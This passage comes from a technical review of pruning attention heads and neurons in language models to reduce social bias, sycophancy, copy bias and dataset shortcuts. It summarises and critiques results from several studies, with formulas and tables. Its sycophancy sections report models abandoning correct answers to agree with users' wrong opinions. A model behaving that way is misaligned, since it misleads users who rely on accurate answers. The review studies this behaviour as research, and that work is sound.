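| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.40 / 35.6 | 0.22 / 47.2 | 0.24 / 41.9 | 0.17 / 54 million |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.44 / 17.4 | 0.34 / 19.4 | 0.29 / 18.5 | 0.41 / 17.4 |
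| GPT-J 6B | 0.45 / 11.7 | 0.29 / 13.2 | 0.26 / 13.2 | 0.38 / 14.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.40 / 6.8 | 0.34 / 6.8 | 0.32 / 7.2 | 0.38 / 9.5 |

The search did better than individual scores on both measures in four of the six models. A randomly pruned GPT-Neo has the lowest bias in the table, but its perplexity is 54 million and it can no longer write language. Dasu and colleagues point out that meaningless text scores as less biased.

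In GPT-2, random pruning reduced bias three quarters as much as the search did, with slightly higher perplexity. In the three largest models, it reduced bias between a fifth and two fifths as much, so the choice of heads mattered more there. Perplexity is the only evidence about the models' other abilities.

Pruning the heads chosen for gender also reduced biases for race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models. In Llama-2-7B, racial bias fell from 0.46 to 0.39. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because all these tests use the same kind of prompt and the same toxicity classifier, so a model that wrote less toxic text in general would probably improve on all of them. The comparison also has no random-pruning control for the other biases.

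### Head removal in newer chat models

Chat models often avoid stating stereotypes, which makes the attention heads responsible for them harder to find. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) solved this by planting a stereotype in the model. They added a token for an invented country to the model's vocabulary and trained only that token's vectors, using 500 short paragraphs that gave the country's people a trait such as always being late. They then asked the model the same questions about the invented country and a real one.

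Every head adds a vector r to the vector from which the model computes its next token. The score of a head is its direct contribution to the logit of the biased answer minus its contribution to the logit of the unbiased one:

score = u_biased · r − u_unbiased · r

where u is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of an answer's first token. The score leaves out any influence the head has through later layers.

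The tests covered five stereotypes about real countries and five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Another language model rated how stereotypical each answer was, from 0 to 3. The average rating across the five models was 1.18 before debiasing. The main results combine head removal with a prompt that tells the model to avoid stereotypes. The prompt alone lowered the average to 0.75, and removing heads as well lowered it to 0.51.

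A smaller experiment tested the heads without the prompt. Zeroing 12 of the heads found using the invented country lowered the average rating from 1.18 to 0.87. Zeroing 12 random heads lowered it to 1.03, so nearly half of the reduction did not depend on which heads were zeroed.

Removing heads lowered the models' MMLU scores by about 3% on average. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest drop, from 61% to 56%, while Mistral 7B's score did not fall. Islam and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations of one layer while the model runs. Together with the same prompt, steering lowered the stereotype rating to 0.51, the same as head removal, and MMLU accuracy did not change in any of the five models.

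Both methods also worked on 45 stereotypes that were not used to choose the heads or the steering vector. Their average rating was already low, at 0.42. The prompt lowered it to 0.16 and head removal lowered it further to 0.08, so most of the improvement came from the prompt. For Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B, this test involved removing up to 180 heads.

The best results for head removal are on StereoSet. When Islam and colleagues removed heads from Mistral 7B, its gender stereotype score fell from 0.70 to 0.52. Its score on CrowS-Pairs, which they had not used to choose the heads, fell from 0.63 to 0.50. The comparison doesn't include the removal of random heads or StereoSet's language modelling score, so it can't rule out general damage to the model.

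### Heads that carry a user's opinion

Removing the wrong heads to reduce sycophancy can leave the model unable to answer at all. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, separated heads that carry the user's opinion from heads that retrieve the answer. They used factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly without a suggestion from the user but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong option.

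They patched each head's output from the plain prompt into the prompt with the opinion and measured how far this restored the correct answer. If Δ is the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the suggested one, then

recovery = (Δ after patching − Δ with the opinion) / (Δ on the plain prompt − Δ with the opinion)

Suppose Δ is 4 on the plain prompt and −2 on the prompt with the opinion. If patching one head raises Δ to −0.5, the recovery is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25.

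A head might score well on this test only because it retrieves whichever answer the model gives, so Chen and colleagues ran a second test in which the correct option changed its letter and the user expressed no opinion. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both tests, which suggests that they retrieve answers. Some heads in earlier layers mattered only when the user had stated an opinion.

They then ranked these early heads by how much removing each one raised accuracy when the question came with a wrong opinion, while preserving accuracy on the plain question. Removing the few highest-ranked heads eliminated most of Llama's sycophancy and had little effect on plain accuracy. For Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more heads had to be removed. The model could already answer the test questions, so the accuracy figures do not measure general capability.

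Eight of the ten heads most important for carrying the user's opinion were the same when the question had no answer options, when the user objected in a second message, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. Only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?". Some of the heads involved there seem to suppress the model's original answer, so a repair for stated opinions would probably leave much of this behaviour in place.

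### Redundancy in larger models

Removing attention heads linked to sycophancy can make a model more sycophantic. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked heads by how much their contribution changes between prompts where the user is right and prompts where the user is wrong, then made a second ranking by comparing true statements with false ones. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 heads were in the top 15 of both rankings. Silencing these 13 raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% before, 70% after). These heads apparently help the model resist false claims, but a method that pruned the most active heads would have removed them.

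Disabling the shared heads had no clear effect on sycophancy in the largest models. In Llama-3.1-70B, 57 of the 5,120 heads were in the top 72 of both lists. Pandey attributes the lack of effect to redundancy, meaning that other heads can do the same job when these are missing. Two other experiments support that explanation by showing that the signal was still important. Patching the shared heads restored most of the difference that a wrong opinion had made, and deleting the sycophancy direction from the model's activations raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B.

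Some heads can make up for the loss of others, which makes it harder to tell whether a bias depends on a few heads or many. A ranking can show that a few heads contribute more than the rest, as Yang and colleagues found in BERT, but the bias may survive without them. A head whose removal barely changes the measured bias may still carry it along with several others. Searching over sets of heads can in principle find such groups, but the largest model that Dasu and colleagues searched had a fifth as many heads as Llama-3.1-70B. Removing the backup heads as well would also put more of the model's other abilities at risk.

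Yang and colleagues note that the feed-forward layers may also carry stereotypes, and pruning attention heads leaves the neurons in those layers intact.

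## Experiments that zero single neurons

A feed-forward neuron is a much smaller part of a model than an attention head. Llama 3.1 8B has 448 neurons for every head, so zeroing a few hundred of them should remove less of the model's other knowledge than zeroing heads does, if researchers can find the neurons that contribute to the bias. Removing each neuron in turn and rerunning a bias test, as Zayed and colleagues did with heads, would take far too long. Some researchers use gradients, which give scores for many neurons at once, while others compare the neurons' activations on different prompts. All the experiments in this section concern social bias.

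### Integrated gap gradients

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, introduced a score called integrated gap gradients, or IG². It estimates how much one neuron contributes to a model's preference for one social group over another. In the version that Gamboa and colleagues later used, the calculation has four steps:

1. Give the model a sentence with a blank, such as "___ are always too sensitive about things". The gap is the probability of the stereotyped word ("Women") minus the probability of the other word ("Men").
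2. Set one neuron's activation to zero, then raise it to its normal value w in m equal steps.
3. At each step, compute the gradient of the gap, which is the rate at which the gap grows as the activation rises.
4. Add up the gradients and multiply the sum by w / m.

In symbols,

IG² = (w / m) · Σₖ ∂[P(d₁ | kw/m) − P(d₂ | kw/m)] / ∂w, for k = 1, …, m

where d₁ is the stereotyped word, d₂ is the other word, and P(d | a) is the probability of word d when the neuron's activation is a. Both studies used 20 steps.

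Suppose the model gives "Women" a probability of 0.55 and "Men" 0.25, a gap of 0.30. The neuron's normal activation is 2, and as it rises from 0 to 2 in four steps, the gradients are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.05. They add up to 0.40, so the score is 0.40 × 2/4 = 0.20. The score approximates how much the gap grows over that rise, so setting the neuron to zero should leave a gap of about 0.10. The last gradient alone would give a score of only 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. A score of −0.20 would mean that the neuron narrows the gap, and that setting it to zero would widen the gap to about 0.50.

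Researchers combine each neuron's scores from many prompts and choose the neurons with the highest results. These scores are still approximate. Gamboa and colleagues scored about 458,000 neurons in Llama on roughly 4,300 prompts in nine GPU hours. Treating each neuron separately would have taken about 39 billion runs of the model, so their computation must have varied many neurons together. As with attention heads, adding the scores of several neurons also doesn't give the effect of silencing them all at once.

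Liu and colleagues' original formula uses the absolute value of the gap, so it measures how much a neuron widens the gap in either direction. If the model gives the counter-stereotypical word a higher probability, such as "Men" in the example sentence, a neuron that pushes towards "Women" narrows the gap. This neuron gets a negative score from the original formula and is kept, but it gets a positive score from the signed version and may be removed. Pruning with the original formula therefore aims for equal probabilities, whereas pruning with the signed version aims for fewer stereotyped answers and can push a model past neutral.

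### Early results in BERT and RoBERTa

Liu and colleagues built 193,800 prompts such as "The Gender of this lonely person is ___" and compared the probabilities of two groups. Of BERT's about 37,000 neurons, they found an average of between one (gender) and 15 (ethnicity) per bias. More than half were in the last of the model's 12 layers.

As a check, they used FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa retrained on text with altered references to social groups. Zeroing the selected neurons shrank the gap between women and men described with negative adjectives by 23%, and doubling the neurons' activations widened it by 29%. Zeroing or doubling the same number of other, randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

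They then tested the debiasing method on StereoSet. For comparison, they also zeroed every neuron that contributed to either group's probability, whether or not it contributed to the gap between the two probabilities.

| Model | Neurons silenced | Stereotype score (0.5 is neutral) | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 0.57 | 87.3 |
| | selected by IG² | 0.53 | 86.6 |
| | all those linked to either group | 0.51 | 31.5 |
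| RoBERTa | none | 0.62 | 91.7 |
| | selected by IG² | 0.57 | 91.4 |
| | all those linked to either group | 0.54 | 30.6 |

The cruder method produced the least biased scores, but only by badly damaging the models. A language modelling score of 31 is worse than chance, because it means the model rates the unrelated word as more likely in over two thirds of cases. IG² moved the bias scores 60% closer to neutral in BERT and 40% closer in RoBERTa, while lowering the language modelling score by less than one point. However, the language modelling score is an easy test, and Liu and colleagues report no results on knowledge or reasoning.

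The comparison between RoBERTa and FairBERTa also shows that retraining did not remove such neurons. Their average number per bias stayed at about ten, but the share in the first two layers rose from 3% to 26%. Anyone who wanted to zero these neurons after retraining would have to search for them again.

*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) reports a similar experiment with other tests of ability. Zeroing the selected neurons raised perplexity on stereotyped prompts, which suggests that the models assigned those prompts lower probability. Zeroing had only minor effects on software engineering tasks, with slight losses in detecting sentiment and tone.

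### Five hundred neurons in three multilingual models

Gamboa and colleagues applied the signed score to three current chat models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They chose neurons using translated sentences from CrowS-Pairs, zeroed the 500 with the highest scores, and measured bias on versions of BBQ in the same languages. The 500 neurons make up 0.11% to 0.14% of each model's total.

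They also tried a simpler method, activation entropy, which selects neurons that are often active on text with one kind of bias but rarely on text with other kinds or on Wikipedia articles. The knowledge score in the table is accuracy on exam questions in the four languages.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ bias score, original | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| After zeroing neurons chosen by entropy | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
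| After zeroing neurons chosen by IG² | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Reduction with IG² | 85% | 22% | 26% |
| Knowledge, original (%) | 53.5 | 57.1 | 41.0 |
| Knowledge after zeroing with IG² (%) | 43.2 | 52.7 | 39.5 |
| Loss in points | 10.3 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

IG² reduced bias more than the entropy method in every model, although the entropy method selected more neurons, an average of 747 to 1,691 for each kind of bias. The choice of neurons therefore mattered, but the experiment had no control that pruned random neurons.

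The score fell much more in some languages than in others, which the averages don't show. In Olmo, it fell by 56% in Filipino and 45% in Chinese, but by only 10% in English and 5% in German. In Gemma, it fell by 36% in German and 11% in English. The improvement in English was therefore small in both models, from 0.54 to 0.48 in Gemma and from 0.40 to 0.36 in Olmo.

The score may also exaggerate the improvement, because it covers only the 150 stereotypes on which each original model was most biased and gives the strongest ones the most weight. Extreme values like these would tend to fall even if zeroing neurons only changed the model's answers at random. Any stereotype outside the 150 that became stronger would not affect the score.

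### Neurons shared between languages and kinds of bias

Gamboa and colleagues also selected 500 neurons separately for each language and each kind of bias, then counted the neurons that each pair of sets shared. Two random sets of 500 would share less than one neuron on average.

Sets for different languages shared between 7% and 31% of their neurons. English and Chinese shared the most in each of the three models, and pairs that included Filipino tended to share the least. Gamboa and colleagues attribute this to the amount of text in each language that the models saw in training. Differences in topic may also explain part of it, because the Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexual orientation, whereas those in the other languages covered seven kinds of bias.

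Sets for different kinds of bias shared between 11% and 81% of their neurons. Gamboa and colleagues conclude that gender, nationality and social class are central to how models represent bias, because the neurons for these three tend to overlap most with those for other kinds of bias. Their results support this better for nationality and class than for gender. In Gemma, gender had the lowest average overlap of all seven kinds, and in Olmo, religion had the highest.

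Most of the neurons were in the last layers, as in BERT. But in Llama, many of the neurons linked to disability were in the early layers, and they overlapped with the other sets by only 14% on average, so a repair based on gender or nationality would probably miss many of them. Even when two biases share a neuron, zeroing it may not reduce both, because the neuron could promote one stereotype and counteract another.

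### How much of Llama's improvement could be damage

Llama had both the largest reduction in bias and the largest loss of knowledge. Its BBQ bias score fell almost to zero in three of the four languages and to 0.12 in Chinese. Damage to the model can also bring this score close to zero, and Gamboa and colleagues do not report how often the models answered BBQ questions correctly, which would help show whether that happened.

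In the knowledge results, Llama's margin above the 25% expected from guessing shrank from 28.5 points to 18.2, a loss of 36%. Zeroing the neurons would cause this loss if it turned 36% of Llama's answers into random guesses. The same amount of guessing on BBQ would also lower the bias score by 36%. As a rough estimate, damage of this kind could therefore explain about two fifths of Llama's 85% reduction in bias score.

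The same calculation gives 14% for Gemma, out of a reduction of 22%, and 9% for Olmo, out of 26%. By this measure, damage accounts for the least in Olmo's smaller improvement and the most in Gemma's. These estimates may be too low, because they assume that the models would guess equally often on both tests. Many of the neurons are in the last layers, just before the model picks A, B or C, so zeroing them could make it favour one letter on BBQ without affecting the exam questions as much.

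The result for Llama is therefore good evidence that these neurons influence its answers to BBQ questions, but weak evidence that the model became 85% fairer.

### Why the sign of a score matters

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, chose neurons by comparing their activations directly, without gradients. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "The [Black/Asian] neighbor knocked on the door. The resident decided". For each neuron they took the average activation over all tokens of each prompt. The score is

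BiasScore = (1 / |P|) · Σₚ |ā₁ − ā₂|

where P is the set of prompt pairs, and ā₁ and ā₂ are the neuron's average activations on the two prompts of pair p.

The absolute value makes it impossible to tell whether a neuron promotes a stereotype or counteracts it. Suppose two neurons have an average activation of 0.9 when a prompt mentions a Muslim and 0.4 when it mentions a Christian, so both score 0.5. If the first makes a hostile continuation more likely and the second makes it less likely, zeroing the first reduces bias, zeroing the second increases it, and zeroing both might change very little.

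Dropping the absolute value alone would not distinguish the two neurons in this example. Both respond more strongly to "Muslim", so the signed difference is +0.5 for each. They differ in their effect on the model's answer, which IG² measures and BiasScore does not.

The main tests used Llama-3.2-1B, which has 131,072 feed-forward neurons, and the larger Llama-3.2-3B. This table shows BBQ scores for religion after the neurons that scored highest for religion were zeroed.

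| Neurons zeroed | 1B: ambiguous questions | 1B: questions with the answer given | 3B: ambiguous questions | 3B: questions with the answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.048 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.067 | 0.040 |
| 20 | – | – | 0.015 | −0.017 |
| 40 | 0.067 | 0.066 | – | – |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons reduced bias on ambiguous questions, but zeroing 40 raised it above its original level. In the larger model, zeroing five neurons raised bias slightly, and zeroing 20 lowered it by three quarters. The effect also depended on the prompt. Zeroing the top five neurons for race made the smaller model's continuation less violent in a story about a Black man and a police officer, but added hostility to its continuation of a story about a Latino family moving into a neighbourhood.

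Martra and colleagues conclude that their method selected both neurons that promote bias and neurons that restrain it. In the smaller model, stereotyped answers to BBQ's 600 ambiguous questions about religion outnumbered counter-stereotyped ones by 32 before pruning, by 22 with five neurons zeroed, and by 40 with 40 zeroed. A mixture of neurons would explain this pattern, but so would chance, because zeroing a few unimportant neurons might shift as many answers. The study has no random-pruning control to rule this out. The change in the larger model, from 36 to 9, is more convincing.

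The smaller model is also a poor subject for this test because it could hardly do the task, which is why its bias score was low. It chose "unknown" for only 10% of ambiguous questions. When the answer was in the text, it was right 52% of the time, close to what it would get by picking one of the two people at random.

Zeroing five or 20 neurons barely changed the smaller model's ability. Across five tests of language, knowledge and reasoning, the four versions tested kept 99.5% of the original performance on average, and never less than 97.9%. Martra and colleagues did not run these tests on the version with 40 neurons zeroed.

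### Neurons that hold bias down

If some neurons restrain bias, zeroing them should make a model more biased. In *I CAN Debias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in the attention layers of three chat models. They define a neuron as one column of the matrices that compute queries, keys and values, unlike the feed-forward neurons discussed above.

For each kind of bias, the researchers took ten ambiguous BBQ questions that the model had answered without bias and ten that it had answered with bias. They zeroed one column at a time and measured how much the layer's output changed. They were looking for columns whose effect was similar within each group of questions but different between the groups. The text says that low scores mark the best columns, but the printed formula gives the lowest scores to columns with the opposite pattern. A missing minus sign would explain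 this discrepancy, but some doubt remains about what the selected columns have in common.

The effect of zeroing them was drastic. The table gives the percentage of ambiguous questions that each model correctly answered with "can't answer".

| Model | Original | Random columns zeroed | Selected columns zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 70.9 | 63.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 59.9 | 2.3 |
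| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.4 | 68.5 | 2.7 |

The columns make up less than 2% of the parameters, and zeroing a random set of the same size did far less harm. Zhang and colleagues describe the result of zeroing the original columns as a biased-response rate above 95%, but they count every answer other than "can't answer" as biased, even one that names the person whom the stereotype does not fit. The models may simply have lost the ability to decline a question. A model that always named someone would have a biased-response rate of 100% even if it favoured neither group.

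Besides affecting bias, zeroing the columns reduced the models' accuracy on general knowledge, school science and BBQ questions with the answer given by an average of 33% of its original level. Zhang and colleagues chose the size of the set to maximize the loss of unbiased answers on separate questions while keeping at least 90% of responses valid. The figures therefore show the maximum effect of zeroing these columns, not the effect of a typical small intervention.

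In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the selected columns on BBQ instead of zeroing them. This raised BBQ accuracy to between 97% and 98% and slightly raised scores on general tests. Training all the weights on the same data brought BBQ accuracy close to 100% but cut general performance to about 30%. However, the choice of columns made little difference to general ability, since training the columns with the largest weights preserved it about as well.

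### Removing neurons compared with strengthening them

In *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-Following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination* (2024), Nakyeong Yang and colleagues proposed zeroing bias neurons in chat models. Their method, CRISPR, also selects neurons with gradients. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), Pan, Raj and colleagues retested CRISPR on three newer models and compared it with their own method, KnowBias, which strengthens neurons instead of zeroing them.

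KnowBias looks for neurons that help the model recognise bias. It gives the model yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?", and uses integrated gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to the right answer. Forty-five questions were enough to find them. KnowBias then multiplies these neurons' activations by a fixed factor whenever the model runs.

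For each method, the table gives the average CrowS-Pairs score for gender, race and religion, where 0.5 is neutral, and the average accuracy on four tests of science and common sense. CRISPR used a separate set of neurons for each kind of bias, so its accuracy is also an average over the three sets.

| Model | Original | CRISPR | KnowBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.77 / 58.5% | 0.72 / 57.1% | 0.65 / 60.0% |
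| Qwen3 4B | 0.74 / 87.0% | 0.74 / 82.0% | 0.58 / 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 / 66.6% | 0.57 / 62.2% | 0.58 / 63.7% |

In Qwen, zeroing neurons lowered accuracy by five points and left bias unchanged. Scores on StereoSet and BBQ hardly changed either. A poor choice of neurons can therefore damage abilities without any benefit. The loss also varied with the neurons chosen. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was about one point for the gender set and about seven for the race set.

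KnowBias reduced the CrowS-Pairs score much more in two of the three models and kept more accuracy in all of them, though Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B still lost two to three points. Strengthening the same number of random neurons worked much less well, so the choice of neurons mattered. It's harder to say whether strengthening is better than zeroing in general, because the two methods also selected their neurons differently.

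### Does removing more neurons cost more?

The studies differ in how many neurons they zeroed and in how they measured the effects.

| Study | Zeroed | Change in bias | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, BERT and RoBERTa | about 1–15 neurons per bias | StereoSet: 60% and 40% closer to neutral | language modelling score: −0.7 and −0.3 points |
| Martra and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | 1–40 neurons | BBQ, religion: between −31% and +25% | −0.5% on average (5 or 20 neurons) |
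| Gamboa and colleagues, three models | 500 neurons | BBQ, strongest stereotypes: −22% to −85% | knowledge: −1.5 to −10.3 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, three models | under 2% of parameters | correct "can't answer" responses: −93% to −97% | other tasks: −33% on average |

Ability fell more in the studies that removed more neurons, but the table doesn't establish that the number removed was the reason. Gamboa and colleagues removed the same number from three models of broadly similar size, and Llama lost seven times as much knowledge as Olmo. A larger loss of knowledge also didn't always come with a larger reduction in bias, since Gemma lost three times as much knowledge as Olmo and its bias fell slightly less.

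Martra and colleagues' experiment barely affected general ability, as one would expect from removing at most 20 of 131,072 neurons, whichever ones they were. It shows that such a small intervention is safe for general ability, but not that it is a useful way to reduce bias, because bias rose about as often as it fell. The Olmo result is the best evidence so far for a real reduction in bias with little loss of ability. Bias fell by 26% and the knowledge score by 1.5 points, although most of the reduction in bias was in Filipino and Chinese.

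An experiment could better estimate the loss of general ability by zeroing 10, 50, 100 and 500 neurons in the same model, zeroing an equal number of random neurons as a control each time, and measuring both bias and ability. Martra and colleagues varied the number of neurons without random controls. Zhang and colleagues used random controls, but they report results only for the settings that did the most harm.

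## Pruning on one kind of prompt and testing on another

Users ask a chat model about far more situations than a developer can test, so pruning is most useful if it also reduces bias on prompts that were not used to choose what to prune. Ma and colleagues chose which neurons and attention heads to prune using some requests for advice, then measured racial bias on others. Pruning worked less well the more the two sets of requests differed. Two studies of other kinds of bias found that pruning helped beyond the examples used to choose the neurons, but they measured success differently.

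### Measuring the price gap

Ma and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct what opening offer to make when buying an item from a named person. They used 64 first names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white people, with the surname Washington or Becker, and ran each prompt 100 times. They tried 30 products and kept the ten with the largest racial gaps, including a bicycle, a car and a piano, so the starting bias was larger than for a typical product.

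A gap of $30 matters more for a bicycle than for a car, so they used the standardised mean difference (SMD), which divides the gap by the spread of the offers:

SMD = (average for Black-associated names − average for white-associated names) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread within each group. Suppose the average offer for a bicycle is $170 to sellers with Black-associated names and $200 to sellers with white-associated names, with standard deviations of $40 and $60. If the groups are the same size, s = √((40² + 60²) / 2) ≈ 51, and the SMD is −30 / 51 ≈ −0.59.

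That was also the average SMD for the ten products before pruning. If the offers in each group follow bell curves of similar width, an SMD of this size means that a random offer to a seller with a white-associated name is higher than one to a seller with a Black-associated name about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

### Choosing what to prune

The score for neurons is adapted from Wanda, a method for making models smaller. For neuron n, it is

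Sₙ = Σₜ aₜ,ₙ · Wₙ

where aₜ,ₙ is the neuron's activation at token t of the prompt and Wₙ is the weight that carries the activation onwards. With activations of 0.5, 2.0 and 1.5 and a weight of 0.3, the score is 4.0 × 0.3 = 1.2. A real neuron has many outgoing weights, and the printed formula leaves out the step that combines them into one number.

Ma and colleagues average the scores over the Black-associated names and, separately, over the white-associated names. This gives two rankings of the neurons. They prune the set difference

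D = top 40% for Black-associated names \ top 35% for white-associated names

which contains the neurons in the first group that are not in the second. A neuron in the top 10% of both rankings stays. The rule removes one that ranks at 30% for Black-associated names and 50% for white-associated names.

It also removes a neuron that ranks at 38% in both, even though that neuron does not distinguish between the groups. D always contains at least 5% of all neurons because the first group is larger than the second. Ma and colleagues count units in the attention matrices and in each of the three feed-forward matrices, so Llama-3-8B has more than a million neurons by their definition. Each set therefore contains over 50,000 neurons, at least a hundred times as many as Gamboa and colleagues zeroed.

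The score measures how much a neuron contributes to its own layer's output, not how much it changes the price. A neuron may respond strongly to "Jamal" because it helps the model track who the seller is. Integrated gap gradients would give such a neuron a low score if it didn't affect the price, but pruning by this score may remove it.

For attention heads, the score is the largest attention weight from any later token to any token of the name. Ma and colleagues pruned the heads in the top 40 for Black-associated names but not in the top 5 for white-associated names. This removed at least 35 of the model's roughly one thousand heads.

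### Three tests of the same repair

The first test prunes the units chosen on a prompt and measures bias on the same prompt. The second measures bias on one product after pruning only the units chosen for every one of the other nine products.

The third test uses nine prompts about other situations: the cost of services such as tax preparation, the hours a person should spend on activities such as skiing, and the share of income to save for purposes such as childcare. Ma and colleagues pruned only the units that appeared in all nine sets, then measured bias on the original purchase prompts.

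| Units chosen using | Average SMD after pruning neurons | Average SMD after pruning heads |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine prompts about other situations | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning neurons chosen using prompts about other products removed about two thirds of the bias, and pruning neurons chosen using prompts about other situations removed 37%. Pruning attention heads removed less in every test, and almost nothing when the heads were chosen using other situations. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to a context.

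### Why the general repairs may look too weak

The three tests also differ in how much of the model is pruned. A unit enters the second or third set only if it appears in nine separate sets, so these sets are smaller. Ma and colleagues note that the third test changed the fewest components. Its effect could be weaker because bias depends on context or because they removed fewer units. To separate these explanations, they would have needed to prune sets of equal size. They also didn't prune random sets of units for comparison.

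Experiments with KnowBias, which strengthens neurons linked to recognising bias, suggest that keeping only the units that appear in every set is a poor way to find a general repair. Pan and colleagues chose one set of neurons with questions about gender, another with questions about race and a third with questions about religion. Of the four ways they tried to build a single set, keeping only the neurons common to all three worked worst, and keeping every neuron from any of the three worked best.

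Pan and colleagues also found that strengthening neurons chosen for one kind of bias could improve the score for another. They used a StereoSet score that combines stereotyping and language modelling, where 1 is ideal. In Llama 3.2 3B, strengthening the neurons chosen with questions about race raised the gender score from 0.70 to 0.86, while strengthening those chosen with questions about gender raised it to 0.84. The questions were about bias in general and named no particular group, which may have helped.

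In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the form of the answer also changed between situations: dollars for purchases and services, hours for activities, and a percentage for finance. Neurons that affect a price might not affect a number of hours. It is also unclear whether suggesting more hours of bird watching for one group is the same bias as suggesting a lower price for its goods.

The overlap between the sets fits this explanation too. Sets chosen using prompts about other situations shared 12–16% of their neurons with the purchase sets, with the services prompts overlapping most and the activities prompts least. Because each purchase set contains at least 5% of all neurons, chance alone would produce an overlap of at least 5%. The observed overlap is at most about three times that level, whereas the overlap that Gamboa and colleagues found between languages was far above chance.

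### What the test of plausible prices can miss

To check whether pruning had damaged the model, Ma and colleagues counted how many of its answers were numbers within the range of the unpruned model's answers. At least 98% were in all three tests, so the pruned model rarely wrote nonsense or suggested an extreme price for an item such as a chair.

The share of answers within the accepted price range is weak evidence about the model's other abilities. A model that picked a random price within the range and ignored the rest of the prompt would score 100%, and its SMD would be about zero. The range may also be very wide, since Ma and colleagues describe it as running from the lowest to the highest answer across all prompt variations. If one range covers all ten products, $300 for a car counts as plausible. They report no perplexity, MMLU score or other test of unrelated tasks, although they removed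 tens of thousands of units in the first test.

The SMD divides the price gap by the spread of the offers, so it can also shrink when the gap does not. In the bicycle example, if pruning doubled the spread and left the $30 gap unchanged, the SMD would go from −0.59 to −0.29. Ma and colleagues repeated the analysis with earth mover's distance, which measures how far one group's offers would have to shift to match the other's and does not divide by the spread. The pattern was similar, so noisier prices probably do not explain the main result.

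### Neurons that copy answers from examples

The first study with a more encouraging result used few-shot prompts, which show a model several solved examples before a new question. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) examines a cue-induced bias in which the model answers the new question incorrectly by copying an answer from one of the examples.

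They looked for the responsible neurons with a single artificial task, counting vowels. A prompt might say that "New York" has 2 and "Lyon" has 1, then ask about "Florida". The correct answer is 3, and an answer of 1 or 2 counts as a copying error. They kept only the prompts that led to such an error, then scored neurons with integrated gradients, much as Liu and colleagues did for social bias. The score estimates how much a neuron affects the difference in probability between the copied answers and the correct one.

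They then zeroed between 1% and 10% of the neurons in one layer, choosing the layer and the percentage based on accuracy on other vowel-counting prompts. They tested the pruned models on 18 different tasks without further adjustment. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over prompts with one to four examples.

| Model | Letters, lists and numbers (7 tasks) | Word forms and antonyms (5 tasks) | Facts (6 tasks) |
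|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 8.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| OPT-350M | 7.1 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Bloom-1.1B | 3.9 | 4.1 | 1.7 |

Some gains were large. OPT-350M's accuracy at capitalizing a letter after one example rose from 24% to 51%, whereas pruning the same share of neurons at random left it at 23%. The method also worked in Mamba, which is not a transformer. A few results got slightly worse, such as OPT-350M's accuracy at finding the smallest number in a list.

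The pruned neurons therefore seem to matter beyond vowel counting. But the gains were smallest on factual tasks, such as naming a country's capital, which are the least similar to vowel counting. The effect may weaken as tasks become less like the one used to select the neurons, as it did for race. Or copying may cause fewer of the errors on factual questions, since a model that hasn't learned a capital will get it wrong even if it never copies.

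These are also small models by current standards. Ali and colleagues report gains for Llama 2 and Llama 3 as well, on two sentiment tests and one object-counting test.

### Neurons tied to one dataset

The second study, *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (Ali, Katz and colleagues, 2025), concerns dataset shortcuts, which are patterns that worked in the training data but mislead the model on a new task. It is based on the idea that the neurons behind a model's most confident answers sometimes encode these shortcuts.

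Their method needs ten examples from the dataset where the model will be used. The researchers use integrated gradients to measure how much each neuron raises the score of the model's preferred answer, right or wrong. They then zero the 5–40% of neurons that raise it most, one layer at a time, and keep the version that answers the most examples correctly.

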